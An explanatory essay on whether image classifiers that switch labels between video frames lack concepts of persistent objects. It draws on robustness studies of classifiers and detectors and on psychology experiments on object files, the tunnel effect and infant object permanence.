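# Do image-recognition systems that change an object's label from frame to frame have any concept of lasting objects or of what they name?

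## What happens when a system calls one vehicle a truck and then a bus?

An image classifier is a program that scores a picture against a fixed list of categories and reports the category with the highest score. Engineers make one by training a neural network, a long series of adjustable calculations, on many pictures that people have labelled. The classifier works on still pictures, but a user can also run it on a video, one frame at a time. The reported category then sometimes changes even when the scene has barely changed. For example, the classifier may label a vehicle "truck" in one frame and "bus" in the next, a fraction of a second later.

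When a system calls one vehicle a truck and then a bus, the change may not show that it lacks a concept of lasting objects or of buses. The argument that it does is that a system with a concept of lasting objects would have kept the same label for the same vehicle, and one with a concept of a bus would not have confused a bus with a truck.

The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Thinks Everything Is a Minivan* describes videos of Tesla's image-recognition system that a hacker had posted online. The system had five categories for vehicles (car, minivan, light truck, truck and bus), and its labels switched between them as vehicles passed from one camera's view to another's. Anh Nguyen, a computer scientist at Auburn University, gave Gizmodo an example of a truck being relabeled as a bus. When a fire engine is rotated slightly, a network labels it a "school bus" with almost complete confidence. His group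 used 3D models of objects rather than video, so this is similar to a label changing from frame to frame but not quite the same.

Published work has mostly treated the question of lasting objects separately from the question of what the labels mean. The neuroscientists Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) write that the standard networks for image recognition, which analyse each frame separately, "lack any concept of an object". They base this on how engineers build the networks, not on changing labels. *Automated Driving Isn't Magic and Shouldn't Be Treated as Such*, from the consultancy Guidehouse Insights, argues from behaviour instead. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then ran over her and dragged her. The consultancy's analyst concludes that the robotaxi's software, which had tracked the woman until another car hid her, "seems to completely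 lack object permanence", the expectation that an object goes on existing while it is out of sight.

The economist Gary Smith bluntly argues the other half of the claim, that these programs don't know what a thing is, in *Artificial Unintelligence* (2021), an opinion piece in Mind Matters. Given a crude drawing of a child's wagon, one program labelled it a business with 98 per cent confidence, and another labelled it a badminton racket. Smith concludes that such programs match patterns of pixels to labels without understanding what the labels mean, whereas a person who sees the wagon knows at once that it rolls, that it probably has two more wheels on the far side and that it cannot fly. One drawing is weak evidence for a claim about a whole class of programs.

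None of these writers draws both conclusions from a flickering label. Shankar, Dave and colleagues, the computer scientists who studied the flicker itself in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, draw neither. They treat it as a lack of robustness, meaning that small changes in the picture cause large changes in the output. Following one picture through a classifier helps show which reading the facts support.

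### From pixels to one label

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, the layers start from the brightness and colour of single pixels and build increasingly abstract descriptions of the picture. The last layer produces one score for each category on the list. A score can be any number, positive or negative, and means little except in comparison with the others.

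Training determines which features of a picture raise the score for each label. In *Computer vision is badly defined*, the vision scientist who writes as apperceptive gives the example of an engineer who collects several hundred thousand pictures of buses and a similar number of roughly similar pictures without buses. The network learns whatever statistical regularities separate the two sets. Whatever the bus pictures happen to have in common then counts towards "bus", including some features that other vehicles share. A bus may have the same wheels as a delivery truck, so when the wheels are the clearest thing in a frame, the network has little basis for choosing between the two labels.

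A function with the name softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If the list has $K$ categories and $z_i$ is the score of category $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. Suppose the list has only three categories, and the scores for one frame are 2.1 for truck, 2.0 for bus and 0 for car. The exponentials are about 8.17, 7.39 and 1, with a sum of 16.56, so the probabilities are about 0.49 for truck, 0.45 for bus and 0.06 for car. The program reports the category with the highest probability, so the screen shows "truck".

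In the next frame, the vehicle has moved a few centimetres and the light falls a little differently on its side. The top two scores swap, so bus now has 0.49 and truck has 0.45, while car stays at 0.06. The label on the screen changes to "bus", although each probability has changed by less than 0.05. In both frames, the scores indicate a large vehicle, either a truck or a bus, and almost certainly not a car, but a viewer who sees only the top label can't tell this.

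The scores can also change a lot without changing the label. If truck scores 6 in one frame and 3 in the next, while bus stays at 2 and car at 0, the probability of truck falls from about 0.98 to about 0.71. This is a far larger shift than in the first case, yet the label stays "truck". Whether the label changes therefore shows only whether a different class now has the highest score, not how much the scores changed. Nguyen's fire engine is the more worrying sort of case because a near-certain "school bus" means that school bus scored far above every other class.

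The label changes abruptly partly because the system has to choose a single word. The textbook chapter *Object Recognition* describes softmax as the usual choice when engineers assume that each picture contains exactly one of the categories. A higher score for bus then means lower scores for the rest. Engineers can instead let the network answer a separate yes-or-no question for each category, so an awkward vehicle may count as both a truck and a bus. On some benchmarks, researchers also accept an answer if the true category is among the five highest scores, which suits ambiguous labels. Both frames of the example would pass by that measure.

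Inside the program, a category is just a position in a list. The software prints "bus" when the second position scores highest, and it would print "teapot" if someone had put that word there instead. In Mind Matters, Smith complains that programmers number the categories because the word contributes nothing, and he is right about ordinary classifiers. His inference is less secure, because the network's activity before it produces the number may carry a good deal of information about buses, even though the number itself carries none. Only examining the inside of the network can settle how much.

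### Nothing carried over from the last frame

The steps above use one picture and the network's settings, which stay fixed after training, and nothing from the frame before. Anyone can check this by shuffling the frames of a video, because an ordinary classifier will give each frame the same label as before. The standard training procedure also treats pictures separately. It penalises the network for each picture in which it gives the true category a low probability, and adds up the penalties. No term in that sum compares one picture with another, so giving two views of the same vehicle the same label reduces the penalty only in so far as the label is correct.

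A single-image classifier therefore cannot represent the fact that an object has lasted from one frame to the next, whether or not its labels flicker. A good classifier shown a parked bus for an hour may report "bus" a hundred thousand times in a row, but nothing in the program records that this is the same bus as a second ago. Peters and Kriegeskorte have good grounds for writing that such networks cannot combine information over time. Their claim follows from the design of the program, and the flicker adds no support to it. A critic who relied on the flicker would have to exempt the steady classifier, which has the same limitation.

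However, Peters and Kriegeskorte's phrase "lack any concept of an object" goes further than this. A program without memory might still treat the wheels, windows and roof in a single frame as parts of one thing. Peters and Kriegeskorte are more cautious about single scenes, writing that these networks "may also not be ideal" for dividing a scene into objects.

The opening example is also imprecise, because a classifier labels the picture, not the vehicle. As *Object Recognition* explains, the task is to report whether a category is present somewhere in the image, without locating the object or counting how many there are, and a network can do well at it by relying on part of the object or the usual background. Someone who says that the system "called the vehicle a truck" is adding the connection between the label and the vehicle.

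### Classifiers, detectors, trackers and video world models

Few practical video systems consist of a classifier alone. The four kinds of program discussed here differ in the input they receive and the information they keep.

| System | Receives | Keeps from earlier frames | Puts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | One image | Nothing | One category for the image |
| Detector | One image | Nothing | A box and a category for each object |
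| Tracker | The detector's boxes, frame after frame | A list of recent objects and where they were | An identity number for each box |
| Video world model | A run of frames | An internal summary of the run | A prediction of missing or future parts of the scene |

A detector locates the vehicle, which a classifier does not, but like a classifier it processes each frame separately. Clarifai, a software company, tells its customers in *Object Tracking* that detection models cannot establish that the person in one frame is the same person in the next. A tracker adds that link by matching new boxes to old ones and giving each linked series, called a track, one number. A video world model, by contrast, receives no boxes and need not produce any. It is trained to predict parts of a video that the engineers have withheld, and if it has anything like a notion of an object, it acquired that notion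 because objects make videos easier to predict.

Engineers combine these types, so a car may run a detector, a tracker and several other programs in a chain that ends in a screen showing one word per vehicle. A viewer who sees that word change cannot tell which parts of the chain caused it. The software company Roboflow describes an object that is labeled "bottle", then "remote", then "bottle" again, while the detector keeps finding it and the tracker keeps following it under the same number. Roboflow fixes this with a program that freezes each track's label once the detector's predictions favor one category confidently enough. This stops the flicker without changing the network that produced it. A changing label therefore does not prove that a system lacks a concept, because if it did, freezing the label would have to count as supplying one.

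### What may last from frame to frame

The bottle's track continued while its label changed. This can happen because a label like "bus" names a kind of thing, whereas a track follows one particular thing, such as this bus. Three frames with the label "bus" may show one bus or three different ones, and the labels are correct either way. Likewise, the sequence "truck, bus" could come from one vehicle that the system has described inconsistently or from two vehicles that it has described correctly.

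Suppose a red city bus passes behind a parked lorry and comes out on the other side. At least four things may persist in a system that follows the scene.

- **The label.** The system reports "bus" in every frame in which the bus is visible. A memoryless classifier can manage this.
- **The tracked location.** The system links the box in each frame to the box in the frame before, so that an unbroken path runs along the street. It can do so with the wrong label, or with no label at all.
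- **The individual.** The system treats the vehicle that comes out from behind the lorry as the one that went in. A continuous path does not guarantee this. If a second red bus overtakes the first, a tracker may exchange their numbers, and then each number has an unbroken path that begins on one bus and ends on the other.
- **The expectation that a hidden object still exists.** While the lorry hides the bus, something in the system stands for a bus behind the lorry, and affects what the system predicts or does. A tracker can do without this. It may drop the bus when it vanishes, and match the new box to an old record when a red bus turns up a few seconds later.

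Success with one item on this list is weak evidence about the next. *Tracking Through Containers and Occluders in the Wild* (Van Hoorick, 2023) observes that most methods for following objects through video concentrate on outlines and appearance and do not model object permanence, though many of them follow visible objects well. A flickering label bears directly only on the first item. The complaint in the robotaxi case that Guidehouse Insights discusses is that the software lost track of a person when another car hid her, which bears on the third and fourth items.

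The original inference thus conflates two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the system represents a single lasting object. To do so, it must have an internal state that carries information about this particular vehicle over time, and it must use the state for that reason. The state must also be capable of being wrong, for example by representing a bus as still behind a lorry after the bus has turned off. The second question is whether the system represents what the object is. This requires a state that carries information about buses as a kind, beyond a position in a list that is labelled "bus". A system could do either without the other. It might track one vehicle perfectly through traffic with no information about what kind of vehicle it is, or it might have detailed information about buses but retain nothing from one frame to the next.

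## How often do labels change between nearly identical frames, and why?

Shankar and colleagues (2019, revised 2021) measured how often classifiers fail on video frames that look almost identical to a person. They picked one random frame, the anchor, from each of 3,139 videos in two public collections, ImageNet-Vid and Youtube-BB. They also took the ten frames before and the ten after, all within about 0.3 seconds of the anchor.

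A scene can change a lot in a third of a second if the camera swings or an animal turns its head, so four people compared the neighbouring frames with their anchors, 71,660 pairs in all. They discarded about a fifth of the neighbours, either because the scene had moved, blurred or changed background significantly, or because a distinctive feature such as a dog's face appeared in only one of the two frames. This left a median of 20 neighbours per anchor.

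### Accuracy on the worst frame

The researchers first calculated each classifier's ordinary accuracy on the anchors. They then replaced every anchor with whichever of its neighbours the classifier handled worst, and calculated the accuracy again:

$$\text{worst-frame accuracy} = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_N}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of anchors, and $w_i$ is 1 if the classifier labels every approved neighbour of anchor $i$ correctly and 0 if it mislabels even one.

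ResNet-50, a widely used network, learned its categories from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. It labelled 67.5 per cent of the ImageNet-Vid anchors correctly, but only 52.5 per cent of the worst neighbours. The difference of 15 percentage points is about 166 of the 1,109 ImageNet-Vid sets.

The 2019 version of the study covers 45 classifiers, and the 2021 version covers 47. Both report a median drop of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid and 10 points on Youtube-BB. The 10-point figure looks too low, because in the full results that Shankar and colleagues published in 2019, only two of about 60 networks lost less than 10 points on Youtube-BB, and the median loss is about 15.

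Real differences between the frames explain little of this. The human review reduced the drop for a larger ResNet on ImageNet-Vid only from 16.2 points to 14.6. Extra training on video frames raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the anchors to 80.8 per cent but left its drop at 15.1 points. When the researchers trained the network on the worst frame of each set, the drop shrank to 6.4 points, but accuracy on the anchors fell to 36.2 per cent. As a share of the anchors that the network labelled correctly, the drop was about 18 per cent, hardly better than the 19 per cent before.

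CLIP, a network OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet, did much better. Its accuracy fell from 95.3 to 89.2 per cent on ImageNet-Vid and by 6.7 points on Youtube-BB.

Shankar and colleagues also tested three detectors, using mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a detector for finding the objects without adding false boxes. The median drop was 14 points. For one detector built on ResNet-50, the score fell from 62.8 to 48.8. When the researchers ignored the labels and scored only the position of the boxes, it still fell by 12.4 points (from 76.6 to 64.2), so part of the problem is in finding the object. In one video the detector correctly labelled a fox and then called it a sheep, but in others it misplaced the box around an airplane or a motorcycle.

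These drops count a set as a failure if the classifier mislabels any of about 20 frames, so they don't measure the chance that a label changes between two consecutive frames. If a classifier had an independent 1 per cent chance of mislabelling each frame, the chance of at least one error in 20 would be $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18 per cent. Real errors are not independent, since a classifier that fails on one frame will often fail on the next, so a rate per frame can't be calculated from a 15-point drop. Shankar and colleagues report that a team led by Keren Gu looked at frames a fixed distance from the anchor instead of searching for the worst one, and found that the best classifiers lost only about 3 per cent accuracy over the same 0.3 seconds. Gu's team did not have people review the frames.

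### The chance of a change from one frame to the next

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measured label changes between consecutive frames, using artificial sequences rather than real video. Their test, ImageNet-P, turns still photographs into short sequences of more than 30 frames. In one kind of sequence, the photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time. In others, it brightens, rotates, tilts or changes size in small steps.

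Their measure is the flip probability, the share of steps at which the top label changes. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, where $c_i$ is the number of times the label changes in sequence $i$, it is

$$FP = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_m}{m(n-1)}$$

A sequence of $n$ frames has $n-1$ steps, so the denominator is the total number of steps. In two of the ten kinds of sequence, each frame is the same photograph with fresh random noise. Those frames have no natural order, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each one with the clean original instead of the previous frame.

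The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a classifier labels a bus correctly in 20 of 21 frames and calls it a truck once, near the middle. The worst-frame measure counts the whole set as a failure, just as it would if the label were wrong in every neighbouring frame. The flip probability is 10 per cent, because the label changes twice in 20 steps, to "truck" and back. A classifier that called the bus a truck in all 21 frames would also fail the worst-frame test, but its flip probability would be zero.

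For ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the flip probability was 15.6 per cent on sequences in which the picture changes size. Hendrycks and Dietterich report most of their other results as percentages of the rate for AlexNet, a network from 2012. Multiplying these out gives approximate flip probabilities:

| Change from frame to frame | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 23.5% | 11.3% |
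| Rotation | 13.1% | 6.8% |
| Falling snow | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| Sideways shift of one pixel | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Motion blur | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| Tilt | 7.1% | 4.0% |
| Zoom blur | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Brightness | 4.9% | 3.0% |

At 30 frames per second, a flip probability of 4 per cent would mean more than one label change per second on average, provided the video's frames differ by about as much as the steps in ImageNet-P. Frames showing a parked bus in steady light will differ by less. The figures are for raw labels, before any smoothing over time.

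ImageNet-P counts every switch among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including a switch from one breed of terrier to another. Shankar and colleagues merged those categories into a few dozen broad ones, so any breed counts as "dog". Neither study reports how often a truck's label changes to "bus".

The rates had already begun to fall when these studies appeared. Averaged over all ten kinds of sequence, ResNet-50 changed labels 58 per cent as often as AlexNet, and the best of the larger networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich tried did so 43 per cent as often. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) reports a further significant improvement on ImageNet-P from a new training method. The newest model in any of these measurements is CLIP, from 2021, so the rates don't describe the vision systems of 2026. The causes that researchers found are more likely to still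 apply.

### Nearly tied scores

The least worrying explanation for a changing label is a near-tie between two scores, such as truck at 0.49 and bus at 0.45. If near-ties explained every case, the changes would mostly be a side effect of showing only the top label.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved pictures by one pixel and recorded whether the top label changed and how far the probability of the original top category moved. On photographs cropped as in training, one version of ResNet-50 changed its label 6 per cent of the time, and the probability moved by 4 percentage points on average. In a harder test, they shrank each photograph and placed it on a black background. The label then changed 20 per cent of the time, and the probability moved by almost 9 points on average. When two categories are nearly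 tied, a much smaller movement is enough to change the label. But these averages include pictures whose labels stayed the same, so they do not show how many of the label changes began as near-ties.

Other evidence suggests that similar categories are not the whole problem. Merging the dog breeds into one category removes many likely ties, yet Shankar and colleagues still found accuracy drops of 15 percentage points. They also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on only the 30 broad categories of ImageNet-Vid. Its accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 61.0 per cent on the anchors to 44.9 per cent on the worst neighbours.

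Hendrycks and Dietterich compared the ranking of the five highest-scoring categories from one frame to the next. On their scale, swapping the top two categories counts as 2, and moving the third category to the top counts as 4. For ResNet-18 on sequences in which the image changes size, the average step scored 3.6, more than a swap of the top two would produce.

### Downsampling and one-pixel shifts

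It is surprising that moving a picture by one pixel can affect its label, because engineers designed convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, partly to prevent this. These networks slide small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern, such as a wheel, occurs. If a wheel moves one pixel to the right, the high value on the map does too. A later layer that adds up the whole map gets the same total wherever the wheel is.

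To save computation, however, the network also shrinks its maps several times on the way, typically by keeping only every second value in each direction. This is downsampling, and it breaks the guarantee. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Take a row of eight values:

$$0,\;0,\;1,\;1,\;0,\;0,\;1,\;1$$

Max-pooling, a common form of downsampling, splits the row into pairs and keeps the larger value of each pair, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one place, every pair contains a 1, and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The change in position alone turns the next layer's input from stripes into a solid bar.

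Splitting max-pooling into two steps shows why this happens. The first step takes the larger value of every overlapping pair, treating the row as a loop, and gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Shifting the input would only shift this row. The problem comes from the second step, which discards every second value, so the result depends on whether one starts with the first value or the second.

Zhang's remedy, blur-pooling, blurs the row before discarding any values. Each value becomes a weighted average of itself (one half) and its two neighbours (one quarter each), which gives 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, repeated twice. Keeping every second value then gives either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75 four times. The two results still differ, but far less than before. Signal engineers have long known that they should blur before downsampling. The sampling theorem states that samples must come at least twice as often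 as the fastest variation in a signal, and a wheel on film can seem to spin backwards because the frames are too far apart to meet this requirement.

The problem grows with depth, since a network may downsample five times or more. Azulay and Weiss point out that the combined downsampling in one popular network keeps only one value in 60 along each direction. The output is then guaranteed to stay exactly the same only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels, or one possible shift in 3,600. They also attached simple classifiers to the inner layers of three networks. A one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5 per cent of the time when the classifier used an early layer, and more often when it used deeper layers.

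Their best evidence that downsampling causes the label changes is a small network they built without it. On tiny pictures, shifts did not affect this network at all, and its accuracy of about 80 per cent was similar to that of a network with downsampling. For pictures of normal size, leaving out downsampling takes too much computation to be practical.

Engineers usually train a network on randomly placed crops of each photograph, so it receives the same object in many positions. Azulay and Weiss found that this keeps labels stable under small shifts only for pictures that resemble the training photographs. People who photograph a terrier, for example, tend to centre its face and fill the frame with it. The chance that a one-pixel shift changes the label was close to zero for test pictures like that, but approached 30 per cent for the least typical pictures, such as a dog at a distance among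 other objects. This matters for video from a car, where nobody composes the shot and most vehicles are small, off-centre or half out of the frame.

Blur-pooling helped less than the worked example suggests. Zhang measured how often a network gives the same label to two shifted copies of a picture. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, blurring raised this rate by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the blur's strength, and also improved accuracy slightly. When Azulay and Weiss tested the modified networks on shrunken photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15 per cent of the time.

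They attribute the shortfall to what happens after the blur. A blurred and downsampled pattern might come out as 0, 4, 4, 0 in one position and 1, 6, 1, 0 in another. Both rows add up to 8, so a later layer that added the values would give the same answer for both. But networks also contain steps that ignore weak signals. A step that removes everything below 5 would leave nothing of the first row but keep the 6 in the second, so the output would again depend on the pattern's position.

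These experiments all used convolutional networks. The version of CLIP that Shankar and colleagues tested used a different design, the transformer, so the experiments cannot explain why it lost six or seven points.

### Unusual poses

A vehicle turning a corner shows the camera a new angle in every frame, and some of those angles are rare in photographs. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), the Auburn group whose fire engine was labelled a "school bus", tested how a classifier handles such changes. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 things found in traffic, including a school bus, in different positions against a plain background. Google's Inception-v3 classifier labelled ordinary views of the models correctly 83 per cent of the time, slightly better than its score on real photographs, so the artificial pictures do not explain its errors on unusual views.

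When the researchers then chose positions and rotations at random, the median share of correct labels per object fell to 3.09 per cent. The classifier easily recognised the school bus from the front, but it failed when the bus was very close to the camera or lying on its roof.

Most of the random poses behind the 3 per cent figure are ones that a driver will never meet, such as a bus hanging nose-down. A second experiment is more relevant to video. Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the classifier had labelled correctly, made about a hundred random changes to each pose, varying one thing at a time, and noted the smallest change that caused an error. This was typically a rotation of 8 to 10 degrees, a sideways shift of two pixels, or a change of about 5 per cent in the area that the object covered. A turning bus rotates 10 degrees in well under a second. These results show how small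 a change can cause an error, but they don't measure how often such small changes do.

The wrong labels were much more varied than confusion between similar vehicles would produce. Across all the poses, the 30 objects received 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Even the confident errors, those with a probability of at least 0.7, included 797 different labels. The classifier usually gave wrong labels a lower probability than correct ones, with medians of 0.21 and 0.41. Confident wrong labels like the fire engine's were therefore a minority of the errors, but they were not rare.

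Alcorn and colleagues suspect that the errors come from the training photographs, which mostly show objects from the few angles that photographers like. Two other classifiers trained on the same photographs also failed on more than 99 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled. A detector trained on different pictures failed on 75.5 per cent. When the team added strange poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training pictures, its error rate on random poses of those objects dropped from 99.7 to 6.7 per cent. On seven objects that were not in its training set, it still failed 89.2 per cent of the time. The network had learned how those particular objects look from odd angles, and little of that carried over to others. This is perhaps not surprising with so few objects to learn from, and the result doesn't rule out that training on thousands would have worked.

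### Other objects in the picture

An object's label can also change because of something next to it. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room and moved it around. In many positions, a leading detector did not find the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. Adding the elephant also made the detector miss a cup and some books that were already in the room, and change a chair's label to "couch".

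To see how common this is, the researchers moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of five pixels. By a fairly loose standard, the detector's results for the original objects changed in 20.6 per cent of positions, often because the pasted object covered something up. When they counted only positions where it covered none of the original objects, the figure fell to 4.5 per cent, which is still strange because those objects had not changed.

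Some of the interference comes from the shape of the box. A detector draws a rectangle around a cat, so the box also contains some of the sofa. Each value inside the network also depends on a wide area of the picture, often extending beyond the box. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested a picture in which a detector had labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". Blanking out everything outside the box did not change the label. When they also blanked out everything inside the box except the cat, the label became "cat". They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label became "dog". This is only one picture, but it shows that pixels belonging to other things, inside the box and outside it, can determine the label.

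Detectors also propose many overlapping boxes and delete those that overlap with a higher-scoring one. If a new object hides the thing in the higher-scoring box, the detector may keep a box with a different label that it would otherwise have deleted. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that chains of such effects might explain changes far from the pasted object, but they did not test this.

A detector may struggle with an elephant pasted into a living room because the scene is unusual, or because pasting leaves sharp edges that real photographs don't have. To address the first objection, the researchers copied objects to another place within the same picture. Labels still changed, and a cow's foot near a television became a "remote". The copies still had sharp edges, so some of the effect may come from them. In traffic, the objects around the bus change in every frame as it drives past a row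 of parked vans, without any pasting.

### Categories with unclear boundaries

Some label changes may come from the list of categories. If an old school bus is rebuilt as a food truck, some people would call it a bus and others a truck, and a list with only those two words has no better answer. If the people who labelled the training pictures split the same way, training would push the classifier towards nearly equal scores for the two labels, which is reasonable given the data. A person who had to pick one word for every frame might also waver.

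Sometimes both labels are correct because the frame contains two things. If a bus and a car share the frame, a classifier may output "bus" and then "car" without making a mistake. Youtube-BB originally gave each frame a single category, and Shankar and colleagues had to add missing labels to 834 of their 2,030 anchors from that collection, or 41 per cent. A frame could have several correct labels, so they accepted any label that matched something in it. The flip probability, however, counts a change between two correct labels the same as a change from a correct label to a wrong one.

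## Does seeing one lasting object require a steady label?

The argument that a system saw no lasting object because the label changed assumes that anything able to follow one object will describe it the same way throughout. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption on adults, infants and monkeys and found little support for it.

Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013) give an everyday example of the problem that all these creatures face. A person sees a car and wonders whether it is the one that drove past a moment ago. The person can use where and when they saw each car, what each one looked like, and what kind of thing each one was, but a label gives only the last of these. Adults seem to rely mainly on where and when, and infants begin to use that information before the other two.

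### Object files

In 1992, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs set out an influential theory of how people follow objects. They compare the mind's record of an object to a police case file. When something new appears, the visual system opens a file and records the object's colour, shape and position. Given time, it adds a name from long-term memory. If the object then changes, the system updates the file.

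The system also needs a way to decide whether to update an old file or open a new one. In this theory, the decision depends on whether the object's present position follows on from its last one, not on the file's contents, including the name.

Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs give the example of the onlookers in Superman who shout "It's a bird! It's a plane! It's Superman!" The description changes twice in a few seconds, and the first two descriptions are wrong, but "it" refers to the same thing throughout. If each new description introduced a new object, the second onlooker would be pointing out a plane in addition to the bird, not correcting the first onlooker.

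A program that outputs "truck" and then "bus" may or may not be correcting itself in this way, depending on whether something inside it refers to the same object both times, as "it" does. A classifier that handles each frame separately has nothing that does this, but its output would look the same.

Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs tested their theory using a method they called the reviewing paradigm. *Visual attention and the reviewing process* (Moreno-Ríos and Tudela, 2001) reports a repeat of a version of it with 18 students. Two empty squares appear on a screen, one above the other, and a different letter flashes in each for 20 milliseconds. The letters disappear, and the squares glide to new positions on the left and right in 130 milliseconds. One letter then appears in one of the squares, and the student names it aloud as quickly as possible.

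Sometimes this letter is the one that flashed in the same square before the square moved, and sometimes it is the one from the other square. The student has just seen the letter in both cases, so a memory that stored only labels would help equally in both. The students were about 17 milliseconds faster when the letter came back in its own square. They had apparently stored the letter with that square and kept the two linked as the square moved.

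The effect is small. In this replication, it was about 32 milliseconds and appeared only for letters that had started in the upper square. The theory does not predict that restriction.

According to further experiments of this type in *What's in an object file?* (1996), a file can record which word a person saw, separately from the shape of its letters, but it doesn't seem to hold the word's wider associations. A label can therefore be one entry in a file, and an entry can be wrong or change without the file closing. Researchers still use much the same idea. *Probing the language of perception* (Caulfield, Halberda and Green, 2026) defines an object file as a representation that keeps referring to an object over time while storing its current and recent features.

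What people say they saw can disagree with their object files. *The relationship between object files and conscious perception* describes an experiment in which two identical objects moved towards each other, met and moved apart, which can look like either bouncing or passing. The researchers arranged the display so that people reported passing on more than 95 per cent of trials. But the speed advantage from the reviewing experiment followed the pattern expected if the objects had bounced. If a person's report is an unreliable guide to which object the visual system has followed, we should be at least as cautious about relying on the single word that a program displays.

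### The tunnel effect

Suppose a red disc slides behind a screen and a green square comes out the other side when and where the disc should have appeared. People usually see one thing that changed while it was hidden. Psychologists call this the tunnel effect. In *A temporal same-object advantage in the tunnel effect*, people watched several objects move back and forth behind screens and had to spot when one changed colour. They spotted these changes better when the movement made the objects seen before and after the screen look like a single thing.

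This result is a problem for anyone who argues from changing labels that a classifier has no concept of lasting objects. People noticed a change more easily when they thought they were seeing the same object, presumably because they then had something to compare it with. Critics of the classifier likewise count "truck" followed by "bus" as a mistake only because they have already judged that there was one vehicle.

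Monkeys seem to experience the tunnel effect as well. In *Dynamic Object Individuation in Rhesus Macaques*, Flombaum and colleagues let monkeys watch a lemon roll down a ramp and stop behind a tunnel. A kiwifruit then came out of the tunnel and rolled behind a screen, so there was a piece of fruit in each place. When the kiwifruit emerged about when the lemon should have, the monkeys looked for food only behind the screen, as if the lemon had turned into a kiwifruit. When the kiwifruit came out after a brief pause, they searched both places.

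The pause rules out the explanation that monkeys simply go to where they last saw food, because the last food they saw was behind the second screen in both versions. It doesn't prove that they noticed the change of fruit, since a pause could suggest two objects to them even if both were lemons. Capuchin monkeys do notice such differences, though. Kersken (2020) dropped one of two objects into a box while capuchins watched, and then let them find the same object every time. The capuchins searched more and looked longer when the object they found wasn't the one that had gone in. If macaques are similar, Flombaum's monkeys probably saw that the fruit had changed and followed it as one thing anyway.

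People can also follow an object without help from its position. In an experiment reported in Scientific American, Erik Blaser, Zenon Pylyshyn and Alex Holcombe laid two striped discs exactly on top of each other. The stripes of each disc kept turning, changing width, and becoming more or less colourful. Volunteers who attended to one disc could reliably tell it from the other, although each disc sometimes looked the way the other had looked earlier. Because the discs shared a position and neither kept a fixed appearance, the volunteers could follow one only by how it gradually changed.

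### Five-month-olds and the drawbridge

Unlike young infants, adults have learned names for things, so their ability to follow a misnamed object might still depend on that learning.

The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that young infants had no concept of lasting objects either. If someone covers a toy with a cloth, a baby younger than about nine months doesn't try to lift the cloth. Piaget concluded that, for the baby, an object is "a mere image which reenters the void as soon as it vanishes". That description would fit a single-image classifier. But to get the toy, the baby has to perform one action to make another possible, and Piaget himself had found that babies only begin to do this at about nine months. A younger baby may know where the toy is but be unable to plan how to get it.

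In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) designed a violation-of-expectation test that requires only looking. Researchers show an infant a possible event and an impossible one, and take longer looking at the impossible one as a sign that the infant expected something else.

The researchers showed 21 infants a wooden screen that swung up from the floor through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. They repeated this until the infants lost interest, defined as looking for half as long as at the start. Then they stood a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, touched it at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen swung through all 180 degrees, as if the box had gone, then swung back to reveal the box where it had been. The researchers created this illusion with a one-way mirror and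 a second, identical screen.

The infants looked longer at the impossible event in all three pairs of trials. If they had no preference, a difference that large would arise in about one in 2,500 experiments. To find the full swing odd, an infant must expect that the hidden box still exists in the same place and that one solid thing can't pass through another.

Critics of such tests object that infants may look longer at something merely because it is new or familiar to them. The design addresses the novelty objection. The infants had just watched the full swing repeatedly, so the shorter swing was the new movement, and an infant drawn to novelty would have looked longer at the possible event.

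Familiarity is harder to rule out. Infants sometimes prefer a display they haven't finished taking in to a new one, and they might also just like bigger movements. Baillargeon and her colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 22 other infants, placing the box to one side, where it couldn't block the screen. If infants simply liked the full swing, they should have preferred it here too, but overall they showed no preference. Those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it, but only in the first pair of trials, so the movement may have had some appeal of its own. The comparison is also slightly imperfect because this second group had more time to look at the box before the test.

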